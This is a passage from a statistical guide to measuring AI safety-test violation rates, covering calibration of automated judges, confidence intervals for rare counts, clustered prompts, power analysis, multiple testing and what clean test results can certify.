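That attack samples many responses to each request, and each one is another chance for a false alarm. If the hypothetical judge's errors were independent, it would have a 99.7% chance of wrongly flagging at least one of 392 policy-compliant responses. A best-of-392 test would then count almost every request as a successful attack, even if the model never broke the policy.

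The researchers didn't have people check the unflagged responses, so they couldn't measure how many harmful ones the judge missed. They also found that four other judges did little better than chance on a balanced subset of the labelled responses. That subset contained only responses the original judge had flagged, so it left out the plain refusals, which are easy to label.

To estimate how many violations the judge missed, the developer has to have people label a random sample of the unflagged responses. Suppose the budget is 1,000 labels and the flagged responses use 240, leaving 760 for the sample. If the judge missed only 7 violations, the sample will most likely contain none. In that case, the 95% upper bound on the share of violations among unflagged responses is 0.39%, or about 46 responses. Adding the 61 confirmed violations gives up to 107 in the test, or 0.89% of all responses,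 and the judge's sensitivity could be as low as 57%.

A second judge can help find misses. The developer could have people read every response that only the second judge flags and a random sample of the rest. The random sample is necessary because both judges can make the same errors. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found requests on which its judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong.

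The developer must also weight these labels before calculating sensitivity and specificity. In the example, the labelled set contains every flagged response but only about one in 15 of the unflagged ones. Without weights, the judge would appear to have a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of only 81% (760 of 939 compliant responses cleared).

### Prediction-powered inference

If a test produces thousands of flags, nobody may have time to read them all. The developer can instead label a random sample of the whole test and combine it with the judge's verdicts on the rest. In prediction-powered inference (PPI), the developer measures how far the judge's flagged rate exceeds the human rate in the sample, and subtracts that difference from the flagged rate in the rest of the test. PPI++ adds an adjustable weight $\lambda$:

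$$\hat V = \bar y + \lambda\,(p_{\text{rest}} - p_{\text{sample}}).$$

Here $\bar y$ is the share of sampled responses that people marked as violations, and the two values of $p$ are the rates at which the judge flagged responses. The estimate does not use the judge when $\lambda$ is 0, and it is the ordinary PPI estimate when $\lambda$ is 1.

Suppose people find 6 violations in a random sample of 1,000 responses, and the judge flags 23 of the same 1,000, or 2.3%. It flags 217 of the other 11,000, or 1.97%. The sample seems to contain a slightly higher share of suspicious responses than the rest, so the human estimate of 0.60% is probably a little high. Ordinary PPI subtracts the whole difference between the two flag rates, which gives 0.27%. But only a quarter of this judge's flags are right, so PPI++ multiplies the difference by a weight before subtracting it. The best weight here is about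 0.23, which gives 0.52%.

In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved that, in large samples, PPI++ with the best weight is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction when the human labels come from a random sample of the test. They also compared the methods on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two models' answers. They used votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, and treated 10% of these votes as the human labels. On a scale from 0 to 1, the 90% intervals from PPI++ were 0.27 to 0.30 wide, while those from Rogan–Gladen were almost useless at 0.76 to 0.96 wide.

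The votes split almost evenly, unlike violating and non-violating responses in a safety test. The table applies Chen and colleagues' variance formulas to the invented test. The last row uses the standard formula for sampling flagged and unflagged responses separately.

| How the developer uses 1,000 human labels | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Random sample, Rogan–Gladen correction | 0.47 |
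| Random sample, ordinary PPI | 0.41 |
| Random sample, human labels alone | 0.24 |
| Random sample, PPI++ | 0.21 |
| All 240 flags and 760 random unflagged responses | 0.11 |

When violations are this rare, PPI++ is barely better than ignoring the judge, and Rogan–Gladen is much worse than ignoring it. The developer gets far more from the judge by using it to choose which responses people read. These figures are rough, since a random sample of 1,000 would contain only about six violations.

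*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) derives a condition for when a Rogan–Gladen-style test is more likely than human labels alone to confirm that a model's rate is below a threshold. For a threshold of 1%, a true rate of 0.56% and a sensitivity of 0.90, the judge would have to wrongly flag less than about 0.3% of compliant responses, but the invented judge wrongly flags 1.5%. Lee and colleagues checked seven real judges on Chatbot Arena data and found none accurate enough to beat the same number of human labels, although GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

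Unlike PPI, Rogan–Gladen doesn't require the calibration set to have the same share of violations as the test set, so the developer can collect violations wherever they are easier to find, such as from an older model. Lee and colleagues showed in simulations that the correction remains unbiased when the shares differ, while PPI becomes biased. But the judge's sensitivity and specificity must be the same in both sets.

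### Judges whose accuracy depends on the model

That condition can fail when the developer changes the model. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) used the same judge on responses from AI agents with and without a memory of earlier tasks. For agents without memory, the judge rated as safe 737 of the 772 responses that a human annotator considered safe, or 95%. For agents with memory, it did so for only 566 of 678, or 83%. A developer who used the 95% figure to correct the results for agents with memory would mistake many false alarms for harm caused by memory.

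Even a small change in the judge's specificity matters when violations are rare. Suppose the next version of the invented assistant has the same true rate of 0.56% but writes in a different style, and the judge's specificity drops from 0.985 to 0.975. The flagged rate rises to 3.0%. With the old calibration, the corrected rate would be 1.7%, and the developer would conclude that violations had tripled.

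*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a case where correcting two models' scores with a shared calibration put the wrong model ahead. On biology questions, the open model Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but one judge was much worse at marking Gemma's answers than Qwen's. The shared calibration put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49 points behind. PPI++, with separate labels for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead but estimated the gap at 15 points.

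Fiedler recommends reporting $\mathrm{Se} + \mathrm{Sp} - 1$, known as Youden's J, for every model in a comparison. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose flags carry no information. A clear difference in J between two models is a reason not to share a calibration between them, but a small difference doesn't prove that sharing is safe. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost tied and Fiedler found no clear difference in J, yet the shared correction wrongly put Gemma several points behind.

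### A judge that flags nothing

The correction can't help when the judge flags nothing. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders for a Singapore coffee brand. An automated gate decided whether each test conversation passed. In one batch, human reviewers reading the transcripts found nine recurring problems, and the gate had caught two of them. In another batch of 100 conversations, the gate flagged none, while reviewers confirmed 23 defects. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the gate caught about 18% of the recurring problems across all batches.

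Most of the defects were ordering mistakes, such as placing an order without a clear confirmation. The exact percentages come from one agent and may not apply elsewhere. The gate also missed more than the judge model behind it. The judge noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations, but its scoring form had no category for cart or confirmation errors, and the gate ignored its scores anyway. The gate failed a conversation only if the agent stopped responding or broke a fixed rule. A developer therefore has to calibrate the whole process that produces the published figure, including any step after the judge.

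When the judge flags no responses ($p = 0$), the Rogan–Gladen formula gives zero or a negative number, whatever the true violation rate. A 0% flag rate also doesn't put an upper limit on the violation rate if the judge's sensitivity might be zero, because a judge with zero sensitivity would flag none of the violations whether they made up 1% of the responses or 50%.

The developer needs separate evidence that the judge catches a known share of failures. If the judge's sensitivity were known to be 0.20, for example, the true failure rate could be at most five times the upper bound on the flagged rate. The ordering agent's gate had caught none of 23 confirmed defects, so the absence of flags could not support even that loose a bound.

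### When people disagree

All of these methods treat human labels as the truth, but people disagree too. Researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for the agreement that would occur by chance. If raters agree on a share $a$ of cases and chance would produce a share $e$, then

$$\kappa = \frac{a - e}{1 - e}.$$

Zhang and colleagues had two people label the same 80 conversations. They agreed on 72 of them, or 90%. But both marked most conversations as free of defects, so they would have agreed on 74% by chance, and kappa was only 0.61. One person found defects in 15 conversations and the other in 9, with 8 in common. In seven of the eight disagreements, one of them had missed a real defect. The two safety experts in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* had a slightly higher kappa, 0.69.

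A second reading can catch an oversight, but some disagreements are about what the policy means. Yang and colleagues labeled such cases "disputed" and excluded them from their error rates. One of their judges, Qwen3Guard, could also return a "disputed" verdict. Counting those verdicts as unsafe rather than safe raised the share of unsafe responses it caught from 45% to 60%, but also raised its false-alarm rate from 7% to 15%.

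The developer of the invented assistant can report both readings. If reviewers couldn't agree on 15 of the 61 confirmed violations, the confirmed rate would be between 0.38% and 0.51%. A mistaken label matters much more among the 760 unflagged responses, because each violation that reviewers find there represents about 15 in the full test. The developer should have several people read each such response before counting it.

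## Calculating the rate and its margin of error

If the judge's labels are correct, the invented assistant produced 240 violations in 12,000 responses. The usual formula for the standard error of a proportion, $\sqrt{\hat V(1-\hat V)/n}$, gives 0.13 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from 1.75% to 2.25%. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends that developers report a standard error beside every score. This formula works well when a test finds plenty of violations and the prompts are unrelated, but many safety tests don't meet one or both of those conditions.

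### Intervals for a small count

The formula relies on the central limit theorem, which says that the average of many independent results follows a bell-shaped normal distribution. With few violations the true distribution is lopsided, and the approximation breaks down. Here are four 95% intervals for two violations in 50 responses:

| Method | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Normal approximation | −1.4% to 9.4% |
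| Wilson | 1.1% to 13.5% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.5% to 13.7% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 1.2% to 13.5% |

Each interval allows a 2.5% chance of error on each side, so its upper end is higher than the one-sided 95% bound of 12.1% for the same count.

The normal interval includes impossible negative rates, but a bigger problem is that its upper end can be too low. The method calculates the margin from the observed rate, so a test that happens to find few violations gives both a low estimate and a narrow margin. A test that finds no violations gives an interval of zero width. With 50 prompts, the "95%" normal interval contains a true rate of 4% only 87% of the time. For a true rate of 1%, that falls to 39%, because most such tests find no violations.

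In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) measured this failure on simulated tests. With 100 questions, the normal approximation's 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. They advise against the method for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. But they drew the true rates evenly from 0 to 1, so most were far from zero, and a few hundred prompts may be far too few when violations are rare. At a true rate of 0.2%, even 1,000 prompts produce only two violations on average, and the normal interval contains the true rate only 86% of the time.

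Wilson's method calculates the standard error from each candidate rate, not from the observed one. It keeps every rate $V$ for which

$$|\hat V - V| \le 1.96\sqrt{\frac{V(1-V)}{n}}.$$

A candidate rate of 13% has a large standard error, so two violations in 50 don't rule it out. The Clopper–Pearson method uses the same exact binomial calculation that gave the 12.1% bound, but allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. Its interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is, though it is often wider than necessary.

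The Bayesian method starts with a prior, a distribution that describes how plausible each rate was before the test. A uniform prior treats all rates as equally plausible. After $k$ violations in $n$ responses, the updated distribution is a beta distribution with parameters $1+k$ and $1+n-k$, and the interval covers its middle 95%. If the developer accepts the prior, there is a 95% probability that the true rate lies inside this interval. A prior based on the previous version's results would narrow the interval, but it assumes that the new version behaves much like the old one.

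Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson and Bayesian intervals because Clopper–Pearson is too cautious on average. That caution is useful for an upper limit in a safety claim. For two violations in 50, a one-sided Wilson bound would be 11.4% instead of the Clopper–Pearson bound of 12.1%, but it doesn't guarantee the stated confidence level.

### Related prompts

All four methods assume independent prompts. Suppose the 1,000 prompts in one category consist of 100 families, each with ten rewordings of one request. If the assistant answers one rewording badly, it is more likely to answer the others badly too. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the results for two prompts in the same family. With families of $m$ prompts, the variance of the estimated rate is larger than for independent prompts by a factor called the design effect:

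$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\rho.$$

Each prompt contributes its own variance plus a fraction $\rho$ of that variance for each of the $m-1$ other prompts in its family. Grouping prompts into families has no effect on the margin of error if $\rho$ is 0, but each family counts as only one prompt if $\rho$ is 1. With ten prompts per family and $\rho = 0.1$, the design effect is 1.9, so 1,000 prompts have an effective sample size of $1{,}000/1.9$, or about 526.

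At a violation rate of 2%, a correlation of 0.1 means that when one prompt elicits a violation, each related prompt has an 11.8% chance of doing so. For 20 violations in 1,000 prompts, the Wilson interval runs from 1.3% to 3.1% if the prompts are independent, and from 1.1% to 3.6% if the effective sample size is 526.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, checked the design effect on real results. A small mathematics model answered sets of 100 school problems. Over repeated draws, the standard deviation of the score was 2.7 percentage points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the set contained ten variants of each of ten templates. The correlation within templates was about 0.74, with each problem's score averaged over 16 answers. For coding tasks from the same software project, with one attempt each, the correlation was only about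 0.04. Neither figure comes from a safety test, but they differ so much that guessing $\rho$ is risky.

The simple formula was also inaccurate when Qiu knew $\rho$. For the ten templates, it predicted that the standard deviation would grow 2.8-fold, but it grew 3.5-fold. For 40 coding tasks from a single project, it predicted a 57% increase, but the actual increase was 16%. The formula assumes an unlimited supply of families, whereas Qiu drew from small pools. Adding the standard corrections for small pools made the first prediction almost exact and the second much closer. The formula also assumes that families are equal in size and share a single correlation. An effective sample size describes only the variance, so a binomial interval that uses it is approximate.

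If the developer has kept a record of the families, clustered standard errors avoid the need to choose $\rho$. Let family $f$ have $m_f$ prompts and $k_f$ violations. Miller's formula then amounts to

$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_f \left(k_f - m_f \hat V\right)^2}.$$

For each family, the developer finds the difference between the actual number of violations and the number expected at the average rate, squares it, and then adds the squares for all the families. If the 20 violations fall in 20 different families, the standard error is 0.4 percentage points. If they fall in only two families, with all ten prompts in each producing violations, it is 1.4 points. On one reading test with several questions per passage, Miller found that the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one.

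Clustered standard errors need many families because they are estimated from the differences between families. When two families produce all the violations, finding or missing a third would change the result substantially. In Qiu's tests, intervals made by resampling whole templates contained the true score 85% of the time with ten templates. The equivalent intervals for coding tasks contained it 53% of the time with two projects and never with one. Widening the ordinary interval using a correlation from earlier results restored coverage to between 93% and 98% for the single-answer score in these concentrated tests. A developer could likewise take the correlation $\rho$ from tests of previous versions, although Qiu found that it varied considerably between systems.

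A beta-binomial model gives each family its own violation rate, drawn from a beta distribution, and estimates the average rate and the spread together. It has the same design effect, but it also predicts how often a family will have no violations and how often one will have many. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations of clustered questions, a Bayesian version was the only method whose intervals had the right coverage at every sample size. But they generated the data from the same model they fitted, so real prompts would be a harder test.

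Hierarchical models extend the idea to responses within prompts, prompts within families and families within categories. The UK AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, provides software for this in *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025). The models use partial pooling, which pulls a poorly measured category's estimate towards the average of the others. This makes the estimates more stable but can make a small category with an unusually high violation rate look safer than it is, so the developer should report the raw counts as well.

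Harm categories don't need a design effect if the developer fixes how many prompts each one gets. The invented suite always has 1,000 prompts per category, so differences between categories can't make the overall rate vary from test to test. If all 240 violations were in one category, the standard error would fall from 0.13 to 0.11 percentage points.

### More prompts or more responses

Some of the uncertainty comes from the choice of prompts and some from the randomness of the responses. Let $B$ be the variance of the elicitation probabilities between prompts, and $W$ the average variance between responses to the same prompt. For single responses, the two add up to $V(1-V)$. With $n$ independent prompts and $R$ responses to each, the variance of the estimated rate is

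$$\frac{1}{n}\left(B + \frac{W}{R}\right).$$

Repeating a prompt reduces only the error that comes from variation among responses to the same prompt. If the developer can collect 12,000 responses and has that many prompts, using one response per prompt is at least as precise as any other way of dividing the responses among prompts.

Miller gives an example in which the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. A second response to each question then cuts the variance by a third, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds. Repeats reduce the variance less when more of it lies between prompts. If 60% of the invented assistant's variance lay between prompts, 12,000 prompts with one response each would give a standard error of 0.13 points, while 3,000 prompts with four responses each would give 0.21.

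Prompts cost money too, since someone has to write and check them. If a prompt costs $c_p$ and each response costs $c_r$ to generate and label, the most precise estimate for a fixed budget comes from

$$R = \sqrt{\frac{c_p}{c_r}\cdot\frac{W}{B}}.$$

Say a prompt costs $5, a response costs $0.20 and the budget is $12,000. The formula gives about four responses per prompt, so the budget covers 2,069 prompts. The standard error is then 0.26 points, compared with 0.29 for one response per prompt and 0.30 for twenty. The developer should average the responses to each prompt and calculate the standard error from those averages, because treating all the responses as independent would make the margin too narrow.

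*Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for dividing a limited number of responses among prompts. After each response, the method updates a beta distribution for that prompt, then samples the prompt where another response should reduce uncertainty most. To estimate how many prompts exceed a chosen probability of success, it needed 43% to 44% fewer responses on two tests of AI agents. It offered little advantage on 100 harmful requests, because the model, GPT-4o mini, behaved the same way on nearly all of them. Estimating a violation rate with such a method still requires giving each prompt its original weight, or the heavily sampled prompts will bias the average.

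Lowering the temperature reduces randomness, but it also changes the violation rate being estimated. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026) found failure rates of 5.5% at temperature zero and 7.6% at temperature one. Miller also shows that a lower temperature can turn variation between responses into variation between prompts, which repeated sampling can't remove.

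The right margin also depends on whether the claim is about the chosen prompts or about others like them. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a February 2026 publication from the US standards agency, separates accuracy on a fixed benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. NIST notes that two models can differ clearly on the benchmark but not on the wider population. A claim about the test distribution $Q$ needs the standard error of 0.13 points. For a claim about only the 12,000 prompts in the invented suite, $B$ drops out and the standard error falls to 0.08 points, but the developer needs at least two responses to some prompts to estimate it.

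### Comparing two models

Suppose the developer retrains the assistant to reduce its violation rate in one category from 1% to 0.5%. To plan the comparison, the developer chooses two error rates. A one-sided 5% test has at most about a 5% chance of declaring an improvement when there is none. A power of 80% means an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. If each version gets its own independent prompts, the number needed per version is approximately

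$$n = \frac{(1.645+0.842)^2\,[V_1(1-V_1)+V_2(1-V_2)]}{(V_1-V_2)^2},$$

where 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on the normal curve for the 5% error rate and the 80% power. With $V_1 = 0.01$ and $V_2 = 0.005$, this comes to about 3,679 prompts. The developer would expect about 37 violations from the old version and 18 from the new one. With the suite's 1,000 prompts per category, the power would be only about 36%, so a real halving of the rate would usually go undetected.

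The number of prompts needed rises steeply as the difference to be detected shrinks. Detecting a fall from 1% to 0.75% takes about 17,000 prompts per version. Related prompts increase the number further, and a design effect of 1.9 would raise it from 3,679 to about 6,990. Miller suggests that new evaluations should have at least 1,000 questions, but that figure comes from an example with a three-percentage-point difference in accuracy. Safety tests often have to detect differences of less than one percentage point.

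The developer can use fewer prompts by sending the same ones to both versions. Only the prompts on which one version violates the policy and the other complies show a difference between them. If $b$ is the share of prompts on which only the old version violates the policy, and $c$ is the share on which only the new one does, the variance term in the formula becomes $b + c - (b-c)^2$.

The reduction in prompts depends on how often both versions produce a violation on the same prompt. If retraining halves every prompt's elicitation probability, and 60% of the old version's variance is between prompts, about 0.3% of prompts will elicit a violation from both versions. The developer then needs about 2,200 prompts instead of 3,679. When only a few prompts give different results for the two versions, an exact binomial test on those prompts is safer than the normal approximation.

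Repeated responses are more useful in a paired comparison because pairing has already cancelled much of the variation between prompts. In the same example, four responses per prompt would cut the number of prompts to about 830. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, also found across many pairs of models on capability tests that when models answered the same questions, the randomness of their answers usually added more noise than the choice of questions. On a coding test with 164 problems, the smallest statistically significant difference was about 11 percentage points without pairing, 8 with pairing, and 2 to 4 with pairing and averaging over repeated answers.

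To compare two models, the developer should test the difference between their rates rather than check whether their separate intervals overlap. Two intervals can overlap even when the difference is statistically clear, particularly if both models were given the same prompts. Luettgau and colleagues treat two models as equivalent if one interval lies entirely inside the other, but a model tested on very few prompts has a wide interval, which could easily contain a much safer model's interval. To claim equivalence, the developer should decide in advance how large a difference would matter and show that the interval for the difference excludes anything larger.

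*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, the July 2026 guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends doing a power analysis, running several trials per question and reporting uncertainty. The guide builds on a NIST draft. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on that draft until March 2026. The guide mainly covers what models can do. It leaves out safeguard testing, tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, and the interpretation of results, so safety testers have to adapt its advice.

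### Testing many categories at once

If retraining changed nothing and the developer tested each of the 12 categories separately at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false finding would be $1 - 0.95^{12}$, or 46%, assuming independent tests. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which gives a threshold of 0.42% for each category. This keeps the chance of any false finding at or below 5%, even if the tests are related. But detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% in one category would then take about 7,200 prompts per version without pairing.

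The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict than Bonferroni. It limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of findings that are false. The developer sorts the tests from smallest to largest p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as extreme if nothing had changed. The smallest p-value has a threshold of 0.42%, the second 0.83%, the third 1.25% and so on up to 5%. The developer finds the last p-value that meets its threshold, then accepts that finding and all those before it. If the three smallest p-values were 0.2%, 0.6% and 1.1% and the rest were above 5%, this procedure would accept three findings and Bonferroni only one. The usual guarantee requires the tests to be independent or to have certain kinds of positive dependence.

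For two violations in 1,000 responses, the 95% upper bound on the violation rate is 0.63%. If the developer wants 95% confidence that the bounds for all 12 categories hold at once, the Bonferroni correction raises this bound to 0.95%. The developer also needs a correction if it advertises only the categories that passed.

A rule that blocks release unless every category's 95% upper bound is below its limit needs no correction for testing several categories. If a category's true rate is at or above its limit, that category has at most a 5% chance of passing. The model must pass every category, so its chance of release is also at most 5%.

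When the developer is looking for categories that got worse, a strict correction for testing many categories can hide real deterioration. It may be better to investigate every category that fails an uncorrected test and then retest it with new prompts. A category picked out for its bad result probably scored worse partly by chance, and reanalysing the same responses would not remove that error.

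## What a test with no violations can certify

Suppose reviewers confirmed no violations among the 1,000 responses in the invented assistant's weapons category. The developer can rule out high violation rates and calculate how high a rate must be to be ruled out. The developer can't conclude that the true rate is zero, because a model that rarely violates the policy will often produce 1,000 responses with no violations.

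### The rule of three

If the true violation rate is $V$, one response avoids a violation with probability $1-V$, and $n$ independent responses all avoid one with probability $(1-V)^n$. The 95% upper confidence bound is the rate $u$ at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$(1-u)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad u = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

For 1,000 responses, the bound is 0.30%. When $u$ is small, it is approximately $3/n$, because taking logarithms of the first equation gives $n\ln(1-u) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$, and $\ln(1-u)$ is close to $-u$.

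James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained this "rule of three" to doctors in a 1983 article, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues advised surgeons to remember it whenever they read of a complication rate of zero. A surgeon who has lost no patients in 50 operations can rule out only death rates above about 6%. Eypasch and colleagues state the rule for samples of more than 30 patients. For ten patients, it gives an upper bound of 30%, while the exact bound is 26%.

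Some reports give the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval instead. For a test with no violations, that limit is about $3.7/n$, or 0.37% for the weapons category.

The developer must also allow for violations the judge missed. If the judge is known to catch 90% of them and people review everything it flags, the bound becomes 0.30% divided by 0.9, or 0.33%. If the developer singles out the weapons category because it was the only one of 12 with no violations, the Bonferroni correction raises the original 0.30% to 0.55%.

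Even at 0.30%, an assistant that receives 10,000 such requests a day could produce 30 violations a day, if it handles them as it handled the test prompts.

### Unsafe models that pass

Kaur uses the term "false certification" for a clean result from a model whose true violation rate is too high. The probability of a clean result on $n$ prompts at a true rate $p$ is $(1-p)^n$. A model that violates the policy once in 10,000 responses would pass the 1,000-prompt weapons test 90% of the time and then produce about one violation a day in use. A model with ten times that rate would pass 37% of the time.

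AdvBench, a widely cited public suite, has 520 prompts. By Kaur's calculation, a model with a true violation rate of 1% would pass it only 0.5% of the time, but a model with a rate of 0.1% would pass 59% of the time. Keeping the chance of a pass below 5% takes 299 prompts at a rate of 1% and 2,995 at a rate of 0.1%. The largest of the eight suites Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts, too few for the lower rate.

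These probabilities apply to a single test. Suppose a developer tests a version, finds a violation, retrains the model and tests again with fresh prompts. If the retraining never helps and five successive versions all have a true rate of 0.30%, the chance that at least one passes is 23%. If the developer reports only the final, passing test, readers can't tell that earlier versions failed. Reusing the same prompts is worse, since the retraining may have fixed only the model's responses to those prompts.

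Littlewood and Strigini (1993) describe a similar problem with ordinary software in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. An attempted repair can introduce a new fault, and they see no way to become confident that it hasn't except to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure.

### How much a clean result should change anyone's mind

The false-certification probability is not the probability that a model which passed is unsafe. That also depends on how likely the model was to be unsafe before the test. Kaur handles this with a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the result is under two hypotheses. One is that the model has an unacceptable rate $p$. The other is that it has an acceptable rate $rp$, where $r$ is a fraction that Kaur usually sets at one half. For a clean test, the ratio is

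$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-p}{1-rp}\right)^{n}.$$

The developer updates the odds that the rate is unacceptable by multiplying them by $\Lambda_0$. Suppose the developer thinks the weapons rate is equally likely to be 1% or 0.5%. After 1,000 clean responses, $\Lambda_0$ is 0.0065, and the odds against the higher rate are about 154 to 1. If the two possible rates are instead 0.1% and 0.05%, $\Lambda_0$ is 0.61, and the probability of the higher rate falls only from 50% to 38%. If they are 0.01% and 0.005%, it falls from 50% to 49%.

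The table gives Kaur's sample sizes for a clean test, with $r$ at one half.

| What the clean test achieves | Rate of 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halves the odds of the higher rate | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Keeps false certification below 5% | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Cuts the odds tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Cuts the odds a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

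The rows about odds compare each rate with half that rate. Distinguishing a rate of 0.1% from practically zero instead takes about half as many prompts. In every row, a rate ten times lower takes about ten times as many prompts.

Kaur also uses the table to argue against critics who consider safety benchmarks close to worthless. At a violation rate of 1%, AdvBench's 520 prompts are enough to cut the odds tenfold and keep false certification below 5%. Bounding one model's rate also takes far fewer prompts than showing that one model is better than another. Ruling out a rate of 1% takes 299 clean responses, while detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% takes about 3,679 prompts per version.

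At very low rates, a single violation is far more informative than a clean result. If the true rate is either 0.01% or 0.005%, one violation in the 1,000 weapons responses would multiply the odds of the higher rate by 1.9, while none would multiply them by 0.95. If the true rate is either 1% or 0.5%, a single violation would instead favour the lower rate, because a model with the higher rate would produce ten on average.

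Sometimes the developer wants to know whether the model can produce working weapon instructions at all. One reproducible example shows that it can, unless the judge is wrong. A test with no violations is almost no evidence that it can't, because a model that produces such instructions very rarely would probably pass too.

### The cost of a wrong release

How far the odds need to fall depends on what is at stake. Kaur defines $L$ as the cost of releasing an unsafe model divided by the cost of delaying a safe one. The developer should release the model only if the expected cost of release is no greater than the expected cost of delay. If $O_0$ is the odds before the test that the model is unsafe, this means that

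$$\Lambda_0 \le \frac{1}{L\,O_0}.$$

If releasing an unacceptable model is 100 times as bad as needlessly delaying an acceptable one, and the odds that the model is unacceptable start out even, a test with no violations has to cut those odds a hundredfold to justify release. The bottom row of the table gives the number of prompts this requires. The weapons test has enough prompts if the unacceptable violation rate is 1%, but it would need about nine times as many if the rate is 0.1%.

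A developer who was already fairly confident needs less evidence from the test. With $L$ at 100 and an unacceptable rate of 0.1%, the 1,000 clean responses justify release if the odds against that rate were at least 61 to 1 before the test, because the test raises 61-to-1 odds to 100 to 1. Most of the case for release would then rest on the evidence for the initial odds, so the developer should publish that evidence too.

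Kaur also calculates the lowest rate at which a clean test can provide a chosen amount of evidence. If the developer can afford at most $N$ independent prompts and needs $\Lambda_0$ to be $\tau$ or less, that rate is approximately

$$p_{\min} \approx \frac{-\ln\tau}{N(1-r)}.$$

With 100,000 prompts and $r$ at one half, a clean test can halve the odds only if the unacceptable rate is above about 1 in 72,000, and can cut them a hundredfold only if the rate is above about 1 in 11,000. Kaur concludes that for harms below this boundary, developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and use other kinds of evidence. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular weapons category falls below it, since nobody has good estimates of those rates.

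The limit of 100,000 prompts is based on an assumed budget, and a developer with more money can test for rarer violations. A developer can also count a more common event by having the judge flag partial or borderline answers too. The rate under this broader definition is higher, and a clean test is stronger evidence about it, but the developer then has to explain how borderline answers relate to dangerous ones. Kaur leaves open whether methods other than direct counting could estimate rare rates with fewer trials.

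### Attacks that distinguish safe models from unsafe ones

A test needs far fewer trials if each one provides more evidence. Suppose an expert attack team succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If the team's campaign against a new model fails, the likelihood ratio is $0.1/0.9$, so the odds that the model is unsafe fall ninefold. In Kaur's example, a fixed test suite would need about 4,400 clean responses to provide the same evidence about a rate of 0.1%. Two failed campaigns cut the odds 81-fold, and three cut them 729-fold.

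A team's high success rate against unsafe models isn't enough to make its failures strong evidence of safety. If the team succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of safe ones, five failed campaigns in a row cut the odds that a model is unsafe by less than eightfold. If it succeeds against both equally often, its failures provide no evidence of safety.

All of Kaur's success rates here are illustrative, and real ones are difficult to measure. To measure the attack's success rate against unsafe models, the developer needs reference models known to have the dangerous behaviour. If the team succeeds against ten out of ten, the developer can be 95% confident only that the true rate is above 74%. With a 74% rate for unsafe models and the same 10% for safe ones, one failed campaign cuts the odds that the model is unsafe about 3.5-fold rather than ninefold. The developer also needs the attack's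 success rate against acceptable models, which Kaur considers harder to measure.

Each campaign counts as one trial, even if it contains hundreds of prompts, because the expert chooses each prompt based on the previous answers. An independent repeat has to start with a different operator or random seed and no shared notes. A campaign that fails to elicit the behaviour is evidence that similar experts can't elicit it, but it doesn't provide an estimate of the violation rate.

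### When the trials are not independent

The bound of 0.30% assumes 1,000 independent prompts. If the prompts are 100 families of ten rewordings each, the bound should be higher, but the clean result doesn't show by how much. The developer normally estimates the correlation within families from how violations cluster, but a clean test has none, so the clustered standard error is zero.

One solution is to take the correlation from earlier tests. With a correlation of 0.1, a beta-binomial model gives an upper bound of 0.43%. Putting the effective sample size of 526 into the zero-count formula gives 0.57%. Kaur recommends the beta-binomial because the formula is meant for a whole number of independent trials.

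The developer can also avoid estimating the correlation by treating each family as one trial. If the developer drew the families independently, a hundred clean families give an upper bound of 2.95%, about ten times the original bound, however closely the rewordings are related.

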